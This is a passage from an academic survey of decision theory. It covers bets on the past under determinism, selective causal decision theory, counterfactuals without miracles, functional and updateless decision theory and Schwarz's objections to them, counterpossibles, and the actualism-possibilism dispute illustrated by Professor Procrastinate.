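Nothing the agent does now can affect whether P is true, so causal decision theory uses the same credence q for both bets:

- First bet: 10q + 1 × (1 − q)
- Second bet: 2q − 10 × (1 − q)

The first bet is worth 8q + 11 × (1 − q) more, which is at least 8 whatever q is. Causal decision theory therefore recommends it, for the same reason it recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

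But nobody can take the first bet when P is true, or the second when P is false, so everyone who takes the first bet gets $1 and everyone who takes the second gets $2. The $10 payoff makes the first bet look so good, but the agent knows she won't get it. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* cites Boris Kment, who compares choosing the losing bet in a case like this to betting that you won't accept that very bet.

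People who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem also tend to end up poorer, but the predictor can make mistakes, so they might still find the million. In Betting on the Past, by contrast, the agent could win $10 only if something broke a law of nature.

### Simone's car

Sandgren and Williamson give a more vivid example of the mistake. Simone is convinced that the laws of nature are deterministic. Someone offers her a bet on H, a proposition about the past to which she assigns a credence of 0.99. If she bets, she wins a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. She has also worked out that H and the laws together guarantee that she will not bet.

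Simone might reason that H is almost certainly true, that she can't change it, and that if it is true she would win a car by betting. The sum supports her:

0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10 = 9,899.9

Refusing the bet is worth $0, so causal decision theory recommends taking it. But Simone can bet without breaking a law of nature only if H is false, and then she loses $10.

But Simone's choice is evidence about H. As she becomes more inclined to bet, she should become less confident in H, which makes the bet look worse, and as she becomes more inclined to refuse, the bet looks better again. Joyce proposes that such an agent should keep revising her credences until her options tie. For Simone, that happens when 10,000q = 10 × (1 − q), where q is her credence in H, so q is about 0.001. Sandgren and Williamson think this is still wrong, because she shouldn't be indifferent between refusing and taking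 a bet she can only lose.

They argue that "if I bet, I would win a car" may well be true. If H is true, then had Simone bet, some law would have failed and she would have won the car. But the counterfactual gives her no reason to bet, because she knows that the actual world isn't one in which she bets and wins.

### Leaving out what would break a law

Some causal decision theorists deny that these agents have a decision to make. Sobel argued in 1988 that such an agent can't consistently think that both actions are open to her. Joyce wrote in 2016 that whatever she does, she could not have done otherwise and so could not have done better.

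Sandgren and Williamson object that Sobel's argument would apply to every choice in a deterministic world. Joyce avoids this by limiting his claim to cases where the payoffs depend on what determines the choice. Sandgren and Williamson argue against him by describing two people, Barbara and Ian, who have the same two options and the same three hypotheses about the world.

| | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Third hypothesis |
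|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0 | −100 | 200 |
| Option 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The first hypothesis guarantees option 2, and the others each guarantee option 1. Barbara is practically certain of the second hypothesis and Ian of the third. Surely Barbara should take option 2 and Ian should take option 1. Telling them both that they have no decision to make would ignore everything they disagree about.

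Sandgren and Williamson's own proposal, *Selective Causal Decision Theory*, adds two steps before the usual sum.

1. For each option, strike out every dependency hypothesis on which the agent knows that taking the option would break a law of nature.
2. Rescale her credences in the remaining hypotheses so that they add up to 1.
3. Calculate the option's expected utility with the rescaled credences, and choose the option with the highest result.

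If D_A is the claim that one of the hypotheses struck out for option A is true, the formula is

EU(A) = Σ P(K | not D_A) × U(o_A,K)

An agent may not take an option for which nothing is left after the first step. The two cases now come out as follows.

| Option | What is left | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| First bet on the past | P is false | 1 |
| Second bet on the past | P is true | 2 |
| Simone bets | H is false | −10 |
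| Simone refuses | H is true, or H is false | 0 |

The agent should take the second bet, and Simone should refuse. Ordinary causal decision theory can ignore a whole column of a decision table by giving that hypothesis zero credence, but it can't ignore a single cell. The new theory ignores any cell that the agent knows would break a law. In Newcomb's problem she knows of no such cell, so the theory still recommends taking both boxes. It also ignores nothing when someone who believes in determinism decides whether to take an umbrella on a walk, because she knows that one of the two choices would break a law but doesn't know which.

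The new theory's recommendation also depends on how likely the agent thinks determinism is. Suppose we add a third hypothesis to Betting on the Past, on which nothing settles her choice, and the first bet pays $10 while the second loses $10. Causal decision theory still recommends the first bet, whatever her credences. On the new theory, if she gives the third hypothesis a credence of 0.02 and splits the rest evenly between the other two, the first bet is worth about $1.35 and the second about $1.53, so she should take the second. If she gives it 0.1, the bets are worth about $2.64 and −$0.18, so she should take the first.

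Sandgren and Williamson distinguish their repair from evidential decision theory, though both give the same recommendations in Betting on the Past and in Simone's case. They say they strike out a cell because the agent isn't free to break the laws, and so can't sensibly aim at a result that requires breaking them, not because the act is evidence against that cell. The difference shows in Newcomb's problem, where the act is strong evidence about the box and they ignore that evidence.

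It is harder to say how sure the agent must be that the past and the laws settle which bet she takes. Sandgren and Williamson describe three possible rules for an agent who is only, say, 99% confident, but they don't choose between them.

- If she may strike out a cell only when she is *certain* that it would break a law, she keeps all four cells and takes the first bet after all. Since people are hardly ever certain about the laws of nature, this rule would leave the repair with very little to do.
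- If a high enough credence will do, there must be a threshold somewhere, and a tiny change in her confidence could reverse what she should do.
- If she has to *know* that it would break a law, the answer depends on what knowledge is.

### Taking the bet anyway

Sandgren and Williamson use the name *die-hard causalists* for people who would tell Simone to bet. These causalists can point out that nothing in the case is really new. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) describes a Newcomb problem in which a fact about the year 1900 replaces the million dollars. The agent greatly prefers that the fact be true and slightly prefers not to raise her hand. She knows she can't influence the fact, and whether or not it is true, she prefers to keep her hand down. Anyone who accepts this reasoning for taking both boxes in the standard Newcomb problem has reason to accept it here, even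 though the state of the world in 1900 and the laws the agent believes in together settle whether she raises her hand.

Sandgren and Williamson answer that betting is wishful thinking. If Simone isn't free to break the laws, it is hard to see why she ought to do something that can turn out well only if a law is broken. They add that if the die-hards are right, believers in determinism can keep causal decision theory unchanged. Neither side has an argument that the other must accept, but a proof in Elga's paper makes the die-hard position harder to accept than it first appears.

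The proof uses a second case. Let D be the claim that a particular deterministic theory gives the true laws of nature, and suppose the agent thinks D is more likely true than false. She can raise her hand to affirm D or keep it down to deny D, and she cares only about being right. Obviously she should raise it. In the Newcomb case, let H be the claim that the state of the world in 1900, together with D, guarantees that she raises her hand. Elga shows that if a theory values each option by the probabilities on the supposition that she takes it, the theory cannot recommend both raising her hand in the second case and keeping it down in the Newcomb case. Evidential decision theory and the main versions of causal decision theory all value options this way.

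1. To recommend affirming D, the theory must make D more probable, supposing she raises her hand, than not-D is, supposing she keeps it down.
2. To recommend keeping her hand down in the Newcomb case, however small the bonus for doing so, it must make H at least as probable supposing she keeps her hand down as supposing she raises it.
3. If she raises her hand, D can be true only if H is true. So, supposing she raises it, H is at least as probable as D.
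4. If she keeps her hand down, H can be true only if D is false. So, supposing she keeps it down, not-D is at least as probable as H.

Steps 2, 3 and 4 together contradict step 1, because they imply that not-D, supposing she keeps her hand down, is at least as probable as D, supposing she raises it.

A committed causal decision theorist who keeps the usual kind of formula must therefore sometimes allow an agent to deny a theory she believes, even when she wants only to speak the truth. That is much harder to defend than taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco defends causal decision theory against Elga's challenge by treating the laws as predictors and stressing that what an agent should do can depend on what she expects to do.

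### Different laws or a different past

A question about ordinary counterfactuals underlies all these cases. If the laws are deterministic, two worlds that obey them and are alike at one time are alike at all times. So a world in which the agent chooses differently must have different laws or a past that differs at every moment. Schwarz describes the resulting problem for causal decision theory in *Decision-making under determinism*. An agent should hold fixed whatever she can't influence, and she can't influence the past or the laws. But she can't hold both fixed and still suppose that she chooses differently.

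Lewis gave up the laws by allowing the small exception, or "miracle", that made bet A look bad in Hedden's third case. McNamara retells an example from Cian Dorr that makes his view hard to believe. Frank has spent his career defending a deterministic law, which is true, and is debating someone who thinks it has exceptions. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, the law would have had an exception and Frank would have spent his whole career defending a false claim.

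On Dorr's view, if the agent had chosen differently, the laws would have been the same but the universe would always have been slightly different, though only in microscopic details until about the time of her choice. As Schwarz points out in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, causal decision theory then gives the answers Ahmed wants. She would get $1 if she took the first bet, since P would then be false, and $2 if she took the second, since P would then be true.

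But each account has trouble with bets on whatever it allows to vary. Gallow shows this in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* with a pair of bets on a claim the agent is certain of.

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

She should obviously take bet a. Suppose Lewis is right and the claim is that no miracle ever happens. If she takes a, she gets $10, but if she had taken b, a miracle would have happened and she would have got $11. If she takes b, she gets $1, but if she had taken a, a miracle would have happened and she would have got nothing. Bet b looks better in both situations, so causal decision theory recommends it. Now suppose Dorr is right and the claim is that the universe began in a particular exact state. Causal decision theory again recommends b, because the universe would have begun differently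 if she had chosen otherwise.

### Keeping both the laws and the past

Gallow thinks that if the agent had chosen differently, there would have been no miracle *and* the universe would have begun in the same state. To make room for both claims, Gallow replaces Lewis's comparison of whole worlds with causal models. A counterfactual is true if some correct model makes it true, and a model with one equation is correct if it meets three conditions:

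- Its variables don't overlap. Among other things, every combination of their values must be possible.
- The equation continues to hold when we vary its inputs slightly.
- None of the inputs influences another.

We can model the bet on miracles with one variable for her bet, one for whether there is a miracle, and one for her winnings. Her bet doesn't influence whether there is a miracle, so changing the bet leaves that variable unchanged. Bet a is therefore worth 10 and bet b is worth 1. A second model, with the initial state of the universe in place of miracles, gives the same result for the other pair of bets.

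No correct model can include her choice, miracles and the initial state together, because some combinations of their values are impossible. If there is no miracle and the initial state is the same, she must choose as she actually does. Gallow avoids the contradiction by ruling out such models. There is also reason to ban overlap outside this case. Suppose someone wins if a die lands on 5, the only number that is both high and odd. If we gave "high" and "odd" separate variables, the model would imply that if the die hadn't landed high, it would still have landed odd, which seems false.

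Gallow has to give up a principle that is part of the standard accounts of counterfactuals, which is that if two things would both be true, anything they jointly guarantee would be true as well. This is because the same laws and the same initial state jointly guarantee that the agent makes her actual choice, and she wouldn't make that choice if she chose differently. An alternative is to extend the standard account by adding impossible worlds, which Williamson and Sandgren suggest, among other repairs, in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*.

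Gallow's theory also gives no answer when the agent bets on the laws and the initial state *together*. Gallow accepts this, because even if the agent controls neither part, it is unclear whether she controls the combination. Thomas McKay and David Johnson's example of a coin that you could have flipped but didn't shows how someone can control a combination without controlling either part. You couldn't have made the coin land heads, and you couldn't have made it land tails, but you could have made it land one way or the other by flipping it.

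This gap matters because P in Betting on the Past is a claim about the past and the laws together, so Gallow's theory seems to give no recommendation there. It may do worse in Simone's case. If H describes one exact past state, H would still have been true if she had bet, just as the initial state would have been the same in Gallow's example. She would then have won the car, and causal decision theory would again recommend betting. She still seems to need something like Sandgren and Williamson's first step.

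McNamara keeps the standard account but says that what stays fixed depends on context. Suppose you decline a bet on a coin that is already in the air, and it lands heads. "If you had accepted, you would have won" seems true, because the question at issue is how the coin landed, so we hold that fixed. McNamara argues that causal decision theory gets both of Ahmed's cases right if what we hold fixed depends on context in this way. Elga had considered a theory of this kind and thought it would be hard to state which facts an agent should hold fixed in each decision, especially when a bet involves both the past and the laws.

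## Which part of the agent is imagined to be different

Before an agent can use Pearl's surgery to compare her options, someone has to decide which variable to set. Salamon points out that a causal graph doesn't mark any node as the agent's choice. In Newcomb's problem, for example, we set the agent's action, but we could instead set the character that leads to it.

"Could" and "would" work the same way whichever node we pick. The things the agent could do are the node's possible values, and what would happen is what follows when we set the node to one of those values and recalculate. When we do this, we treat the node as unrelated to everything except its effects. So if we pick a node that affects more of the world, the agent takes more of the world to depend on her choice.

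### Action, mechanism and output

Salamon considers three nodes that could hold the choice:

- the agent's *action*, such as taking one box;
- the physical *mechanism* that produces the action, meaning the brain or circuitry between her senses and her movements;
- the *output* of the abstract computation that this mechanism carries out.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates the difference between a mechanism and a computation with the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. The calculators may have different circuits, but they carry out the same computation, so both display 7,336 if they work properly.

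Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem scanned the agent's brain last night and is right 99% of the time. If she imagines her action being different, she takes both boxes, as before. If she imagines the mechanism being different, her brain affects the scan, which affects the prediction and therefore whether the box is full. A one-boxing brain is then worth $990,000 and a two-boxing brain $11,000, as in the evidential calculation, so she takes one box. Imagining a different output gives the same two figures, because the predictor's model of her brain carries out the same computation as her brain.

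The other test is a one-shot *prisoner's dilemma* against a copy. The agent and an exact copy of her must each cooperate or defect without communicating, and each cares only about her own money. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the agent's payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem.

| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

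If the agent sets her action, the probability that the copy cooperates stays fixed, so defecting is worth $1,000 more. Defecting is also better if she sets the mechanism. Nobody has scanned her, and her brain didn't cause the copy's, so changing her brain doesn't change the copy's. If she sets the output, both brains give the new output because both carry out the same computation. Cooperating is then worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000, so she should cooperate.

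### When nobody has scanned the agent

Imagining a different mechanism therefore has different results from imagining a different output when two systems reason alike but neither affects the other. Suppose a factory installs the same source code in two robots, and each robot's computer compiles the code into instructions. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) distinguishes two ways of supposing that one robot's instructions are different. On the physical reading, the code compiles differently in that robot alone, so the other robot acts as before. On the logical reading, the code compiles differently everywhere, so both robots change.

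Setting the factory's master copy of the code would get these two robots to cooperate through physical causes alone. But two calculators on different sides of the universe might give the same answer because humans and aliens discovered arithmetic independently, and then there is no master copy to set. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both calculators still *subjunctively depend* on the same function, meaning that if the function had a different output, both displays would be different. Coincidence is not enough for subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the one in Tokyo.

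The distinction can also matter in Newcomb's problem, for example if the predictor studied the agent's childhood instead of her brain. Her childhood is a cause of her brain, so setting the mechanism cuts the link between them without changing the prediction, and she takes both boxes. Setting the output instead still leads her to take one box, provided the predictor used her childhood to work out how she would reason.

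Not every successful prediction depends on her reasoning, though. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, imagine that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. Her eyes would be the same colour whatever the output of her reasoning, so a blue-eyed agent who sets that output should take both boxes. What she should do is less clear if the predictor looks at a gene that slightly affects how people reason. Levinstein and Soares accept that they need an account of how similar two procedures must be before a change in one carries over to the other, and that nobody has a full one.

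### Choosing a whole policy

An agent can also choose a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every observation she might make. This changes nothing in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where she learns nothing relevant before choosing. It matters when both boxes are transparent. In this version, the predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if it expects her to leave the thousand behind *on seeing that both boxes are full*. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, her four policies have these values:

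| If the second box is full | If it is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| take only that box | take both | 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010 |
| take only that box | take only that box | 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000 |
| take both | take both | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000 |
| take both | take only that box | 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $10,010 |

The best policy is to leave the $1,000 behind when she can see the $1,000,000. But if she waits until she has seen it and then compares her options given what she knows, she is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. Under both evidential and causal decision theory, she should then take both boxes.

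If the predictor instead filled the box whenever it expected her to take one box, with no condition on what she sees, she could make every prediction wrong by taking one box only when the million was missing. No predictor could then be accurate. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by making predictions depend on the agent's rule rather than on her action.

Their notation puts all these placements on one graph. In a *mechanised causal graph*, each ordinary variable has an extra node for the mechanism that fixes its probabilities. For the decision D, this extra node is the agent's decision rule, written R here. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow goes from R to D and another from R to the mechanism behind the prediction. If U is the agent's utility and x is what she has observed, causal decision theory picks the action d with the highest

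E(U | do(D = d), x)

and someone who chooses a policy picks the rule r with the highest

E(U | do(R = r)).

The second formula sets a different node and also leaves out x. MacDermott and colleagues stress that both changes are necessary. An agent who compared rules but still took as given that the second box was full would find that the rule "take both" pays $1,000 more. MacDermott and colleagues call a theory *updateless* if it chooses a rule without taking the observation into account.

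An agent who chooses a policy cooperates with her copy only if the graph has logical links as well as physical ones, so that changing her rule changes the copy's. In a purely physical graph, the copy's rule is not an effect of hers, so she defects.

| What the agent sets | Newcomb's problem | Against a copy | Transparent boxes, both full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | both boxes | defect | both boxes |
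| Mechanism | one box | defect | both boxes |
| Output | one box | cooperate | both boxes |
| Policy, physical links only | one box | defect | one box |
| Policy, logical links too | one box | cooperate | one box |

The last column assumes that agents that set an action, mechanism or output take what they see into account, as Salamon's agents do. The Newcomb column assumes that the predictor scans the agent's brain.

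In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett defends policy-based causal decision theory, in which agents choose between policies. The theory evaluates policies because predictors and simulations respond to how an agent would act in a given situation. Barnett admits that disregarding what one has observed is counterintuitive, but argues that it becomes a virtue when an agent has to give assurances that others can rely on.

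### Functional decision theory

*Functional decision theory* develops Salamon's third placement into a general theory. It grew out of the "updateless" decision theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009 and the "timeless" decision theory that Yudkowsky published in 2010. Yudkowsky and Soares keep Pearl's surgery but perform it on a node for the output of the agent's own decision procedure:

EU(A) = Σ P(o | do(my procedure outputs A)) × U(o)

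The graph must show everything that depends on that output, whether through physical causes or because something else carries out the same computation.

The formula handles observations unusually. A causal decision theorist who sees a full box revises her credences and then sets her action. A functional decision theorist sets a different node, the output of her procedure when it receives "full" as input. With transparent boxes, she therefore takes only the second box, as she would if she chose a whole policy. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to choose policies, but they expect this to matter only in some problems with several agents.

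Causal and evidential decision theory each handle some of the standard cases well, so the best argument for a new theory is a pair of cases that neither handles in full. In one, which Levinstein and Soares take from Ahmed, Death tells the agent that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already written down whether he will look in Damascus or Aleppo, and he predicts her movements perfectly. She can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1 to let a coin that even Death can't predict choose the city. Surviving is worth $1,000 to her.

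| | Causal decision theory | Functional decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 × (1 − q) | 0 |
| Go to Aleppo | 1,000 × q | 0 |
| Buy the coin | 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = 499 | 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = 499 |

Here q is her credence that Death will be in Damascus. Whatever q is, at least one of staying and leaving is worth 500 or more according to causal decision theory, so she turns down the coin and dies. If she instead sets her procedure's output, Death's book changes with it, and only the coin gives her a chance of surviving.

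Evidential decision theory also recommends the coin, but it goes wrong in the other case. The agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor who knows whether the rumour is true has sent her a letter asking for $1,000. The letter explains that the predictor would send it only if either the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't. Once she has the letter, she can infer that the house has no termites if she pays and has termites if she doesn't. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends paying.

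But paying doesn't get rid of termites. Suppose one house in ten has them. If her procedure's output on receiving such a letter is "pay", she loses 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = $100,900 on average. If it is "refuse", she loses $100,000 on average. Functional decision theory therefore recommends refusing. So does causal decision theory, for the simpler reason that her payment can't affect the termites. Of the three theories, only functional decision theory recommends both buying the coin and refusing to pay.

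Not everyone accepts both verdicts as a test. Schwarz (2018) says in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he knows of no case where causal decision theory, properly spelled out, goes wrong.

### Blackmail and money in plain sight

Schwarz also thinks some of functional decision theory's own recommendations are insane. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and you can prevent this by paying a blackmailer $1. You will never be in such a situation again. Schwarz thinks you should pay, but functional decision theory tells you to refuse, because blackmailers who are good at predicting people rarely blackmail those who would refuse. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

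He makes the same complaint about the transparent boxes. The agent can see the million, and nothing she does will make it vanish. If she takes both boxes, she gets an extra $1,000, and the same is true if she sees that the second box is empty. So in any situation she might actually face, the causal decision theorist gets more.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that these comparisons leave out how the agent came to be in the situation. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, someone who would take both boxes hardly ever sees a million to take. They compare the problem to one from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 once she gets there. The driver can't enforce this but is very good at detecting lies. Once the agent is in the city, paying gains her nothing, so both causal and evidential decision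 theory tell her not to pay. Since she could foresee this in the desert, she couldn't honestly promise to pay, and the driver would have left her there. Many people think she should pay the driver but take both transparent boxes, although the two problems have the same structure. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that we shouldn't put much trust in our intuitions about either.

Functional decision theory tells an agent to refuse blackmail only when being someone who refuses costs less on average than being someone who pays. Suppose the release of a secret would cost the agent $1,000,000 and the blackmailer wants $1,000. If she is someone who pays, she always gets blackmailed and loses $1,000. If she is someone who refuses, she loses the million only when the blackmailer wrongly expects her to pay. If that happens 0.09% of the time, refusing costs her $900 on average, so she should refuse. At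 0.11%, it costs $1,100, so she should pay.

This weakens Schwarz's example. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and the blackmailer wants only $1, the theory recommends refusing only if the blackmailer would mistakenly target fewer than one in a million refusers. With any ordinary blackmailer, it recommends paying. But if the blackmailer were that accurate, the theory would recommend refusing, as Schwarz describes, and a refuser who was targeted by mistake would have to accept ruin to save $1.

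One reader of Schwarz's blog defends functional decision theory by arguing that if the predictor is perfect, the situations in which the theory's followers do worse can't arise, and if it is merely reliable, they arise less often than those in which the followers do better. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish functional decision theorists often do better on average across a population, but he thinks a better test is to put agents in a wide range of decision problems, however those came about, and see who does best. Another reader suggests that the person holding the blackmail letter may only be a hypothetical version of the agent that a predictor is considering, and that her decision determines whether she is real. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical.

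Yudkowsky and Soares admit that someone could punish people for using their theory. They claim only that it does at least as well as its rivals in *fair* problems, where the payoff depends on what the agent does and not on how she decides. They don't have an exact definition of fairness, and Schwarz thinks the one they need suits their theory too well. A causal decision theorist would say that even Newcomb's problem is unfair, since the payoff also depends on box contents that the agent doesn't control. So comparing results can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which results count.

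Another of Schwarz's cases is harder to dismiss as a dispute about how to measure a theory's success. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, his father would probably have had none, and the man would rather exist and be miserable than not exist. So the theory tells him to have children. Here, supposing that the procedure gives a different answer also changes what other people who use it do, including people who lived before him. He ends up with a worse life than a causal decision theorist in his position.

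Schwarz also suggests that a designer could get some of the benefits by leaving causal decision theory alone and changing what the agent values. If the agent in the prisoner's dilemma cared about her copy's money as much as her own, cooperating would be better for her whatever the copy did. Together they would get $2,000,000 rather than $1,001,000 if the copy cooperated, and $1,001,000 rather than $2,000 if it defected. Similarly, someone proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in would not attract many blackmailers. Changing the agent's values would not help with Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that such situations practically never arise.

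### Supposing that a calculation came out differently

Even if functional decision theory gives the right advice, it is unclear what its central question means. If a procedure takes one box when it receives certain inputs, that is a mathematical fact, like the fact that 6,288 plus 1,048 equals 7,336. To work out what would happen if the procedure took both boxes on those inputs, the agent has to suppose something mathematically false. A counterfactual whose "if" clause is impossible in this way is called a *counterpossible*. Salamon's puzzle about the action not taken is therefore harder here. Taking the other action would have required different laws or a different past, but changing either would not change the result of a calculation.

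Yudkowsky and Soares regard the lack of a satisfactory theory of counterpossibles as the main drawback of their view. They considered asking "What if I used a different procedure?" instead, but they argue that this doesn't avoid the problem, because in Newcomb's problem the predictor has modelled the procedure the agent actually uses. To keep the predictions accurate, the agent would have to imagine the predictor treating her actual procedure as if it behaved like the different one, which is also impossible.

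They also point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. This helps while the agent doesn't know what her procedure will output, but it helps less once she does, because she then has to suppose something she knows is false.

Schwarz explains why this could be fatal. Mathematicians often suppose something impossible, such as that there is a largest prime, to derive a contradiction and reject the supposition. In ordinary logic, everything follows from a contradiction. If the agent's supposition worked like that, then if her procedure took both boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

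He also raises a problem about probability. An agent who supposes that her procedure gives a different output must stay certain of basic arithmetic, or she won't be able to calculate anything. But basic arithmetic implies that the procedure gives its actual output, so she would be certain of the arithmetic while giving no credence to something it implies, which the rules of probability forbid.

### "My decision procedure"

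Kocurek, who is a causal decision theorist but accepts functional decision theory's verdicts for the sake of argument, thinks most agents don't need counterpossibles. The phrase "my decision procedure" has two meanings, as does "the number on my ticket" when said by someone whose raffle ticket has the number 7 on it. "If the number on my ticket were even" could mean "if the organisers had printed an even number on my ticket", which might easily have happened, or "if 7 were even", which is impossible.

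"If my decision procedure took one box" can be read *de dicto*, as being about whatever procedure I have, or *de re*, as being about the particular procedure I actually have. Read *de dicto*, it is an ordinary supposition, since I might have had another procedure. Read *de re*, it is a counterpossible if my actual procedure takes both boxes.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the *de re* reading. Kocurek argues that the *de dicto* reading is enough to support taking one box in Newcomb's problem, smoking in the smoking lesion problem, and staying in Damascus when Death is coming and leaving would be tiring. In Newcomb's problem, if the agent had used a one-boxing procedure, whichever one it was, a good predictor would have expected her to take one box. The *de dicto* reading also seems to answer Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because a predictor facing an agent with a different procedure would have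 modelled *that* procedure.

The *de dicto* reading also suits people better, because hardly anyone knows exactly what procedure she uses. The impossible supposition matters only if an agent is certain which procedure she has and would remain certain even when supposing that it gave a different output. Kocurek allows that a person might become that certain through years of therapy or brain scans. The condition is more plausible for an artificial agent that can read its own source code, the kind of agent functional decision theory's inventors had in mind.

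But all three of Kocurek's test cases involve either a predictor or a lesion. A case in which the agent has a copy that nobody scanned is harder. If she had had a different procedure, her copy in the other room might still have had the old one. So unless she also holds fixed that the two of them reason alike, imagining a different output on the *de dicto* reading is much like imagining a different mechanism, and she defects. The *de re* reading avoids this because it is about one procedure that both of them have.

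For agents that do need counterpossibles, Kocurek replies to the worry about probability by distinguishing the agent's language from the theorist's. Suppose an agent entertains the contradiction "A and not-A". Her credences in "A" and "not-A" are then both 1, but the rules of probability require the second to be 1 minus the first, which is 0. Kocurek answers that the "not" in the rules belongs to the theorist describing her, while the "not" in her supposition is hers, and the two needn't mean the same thing. Without breaking the rules, the theorist can therefore record a credence of 1 in A, 1 in what the agent expresses by "not-A", and 0 in A's being false in the theorist's sense.

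On this view, an agent supposes something impossible by temporarily reinterpreting some of its words. To judge a counterpossible, the agent looks for interpretations that make the "if" clause true and checks whether the "then" clause is also true under them. This blocks the argument that everything follows from an impossible supposition, because ordinary logic needn't hold for the reinterpreted words.

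That deals with the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't determine what would be in the box. For that, the agent needs an interpretation on which her procedure takes both boxes, the predictor's model of it does the same, and the rest of arithmetic is unchanged. Kocurek accepts that the reasonable interpretations depend on context, and that in this sense the problem remains. He suggests that artificial agents might learn from experience which ways of reasoning about counterpossibles bring the most utility.

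An agent who uses a graph has the same difficulty, because someone has to draw the logical arrows. Experiments can reveal physical causes, but MacDermott and colleagues note that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how to discover what would follow from a logical intervention. They suggest avoiding interventions and choosing the rule r with the highest E(U | R = r), the average payoff among agents who have that rule. An agent who chooses this way takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem and cooperates with a copy of herself, and she could estimate the averages just by watching other agents. But if she is certain which rule she has, her credence in having any other is 0, so calculating the average for another rule means dividing by zero, as it did with Jeffrey's formula.

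## What the agent would itself do

Someone deciding whether to join a gym has to predict what the exercise would do for her and how often she would go. The second prediction is about her *dispositions*, the lasting tendencies that determine what she would do in given circumstances. But she also controls how often she goes. If she treats her laziness as a given, like the price, she seems to be excusing herself, but if she ignores it, she may pay for a year's membership and never go.

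### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers usually discuss this problem with an example that Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published in 1986. Holly Smith had described an earlier version in 1978. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. Accepting and writing the review is worth 10. Declining is worth 5, because the editor will find someone less suitable. Accepting and never writing the review is worth 0, because nobody will review the book. Nothing would prevent him from writing the review, but if he accepted, he would keep putting it off.

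*Actualists* think he should decline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) defines their view as the claim that an agent ought to do whatever would be best if she did it, given what she would actually do afterwards. *Possibilists* think he should accept, because an agent ought to do whatever belongs to the best series of acts she can perform over the rest of her life.

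| | What would happen | Value for actualists | Best he could make of it | Value for possibilists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | he never writes | 0 | he writes | 10 |
| Decline | someone else writes | 5 | someone else writes | 5 |

Actualists and possibilists can agree on what the agent is able to do and what he would do, but they disagree about which of these facts should settle what he ought to do. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter on this point, who separate the question of how to evaluate an option from the question of which options to evaluate.

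If the professor's only options are "accept" and "decline", the ordinary expected-utility sum gives the actualist's answer, because it counts his later idleness as a consequence of accepting. If "accept and write" is also an option, it has the highest expected utility, 10.

The calculation also works if he is unsure whether he would write the review. If his credence that he would is r, accepting is worth 10r, so he should accept if r is above 0.5. Most of the literature assumes instead that there is a definite fact about what he would do. *Probabilism* offers a solution for people who think a free agent's future must be open.

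### Bad advice and easy excuses

Suppose the stakes are higher, and accepting without writing is worth −1,000 because a student's career depends on the review. Possibilists still have to say that the professor ought to accept. They leave the −1,000 out of their comparison because he could avoid it by writing. But if he accepts, he won't write, and the worst result follows.

A friend who knew the professor well would surely advise him to decline. The philosopher Fred Feldman, a possibilist, replies that good advice can be false. If a child always does the opposite of what we say, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left, but he still ought to turn right. This explains what the friend should say, but it helps the professor less, because he is asking himself what to do and isn't trying to trick anyone.

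Possibilists can also say that he ought to accept, but that *given that* he won't write the review, he ought to decline. But if he knows that he won't write it, he needs the conditional advice. The same is true when no duty is involved. Christopher Woodard describes someone with a fear of flying who would buy a plane ticket and then not board. It is hard to believe that this is irrelevant to whether they should buy the ticket.

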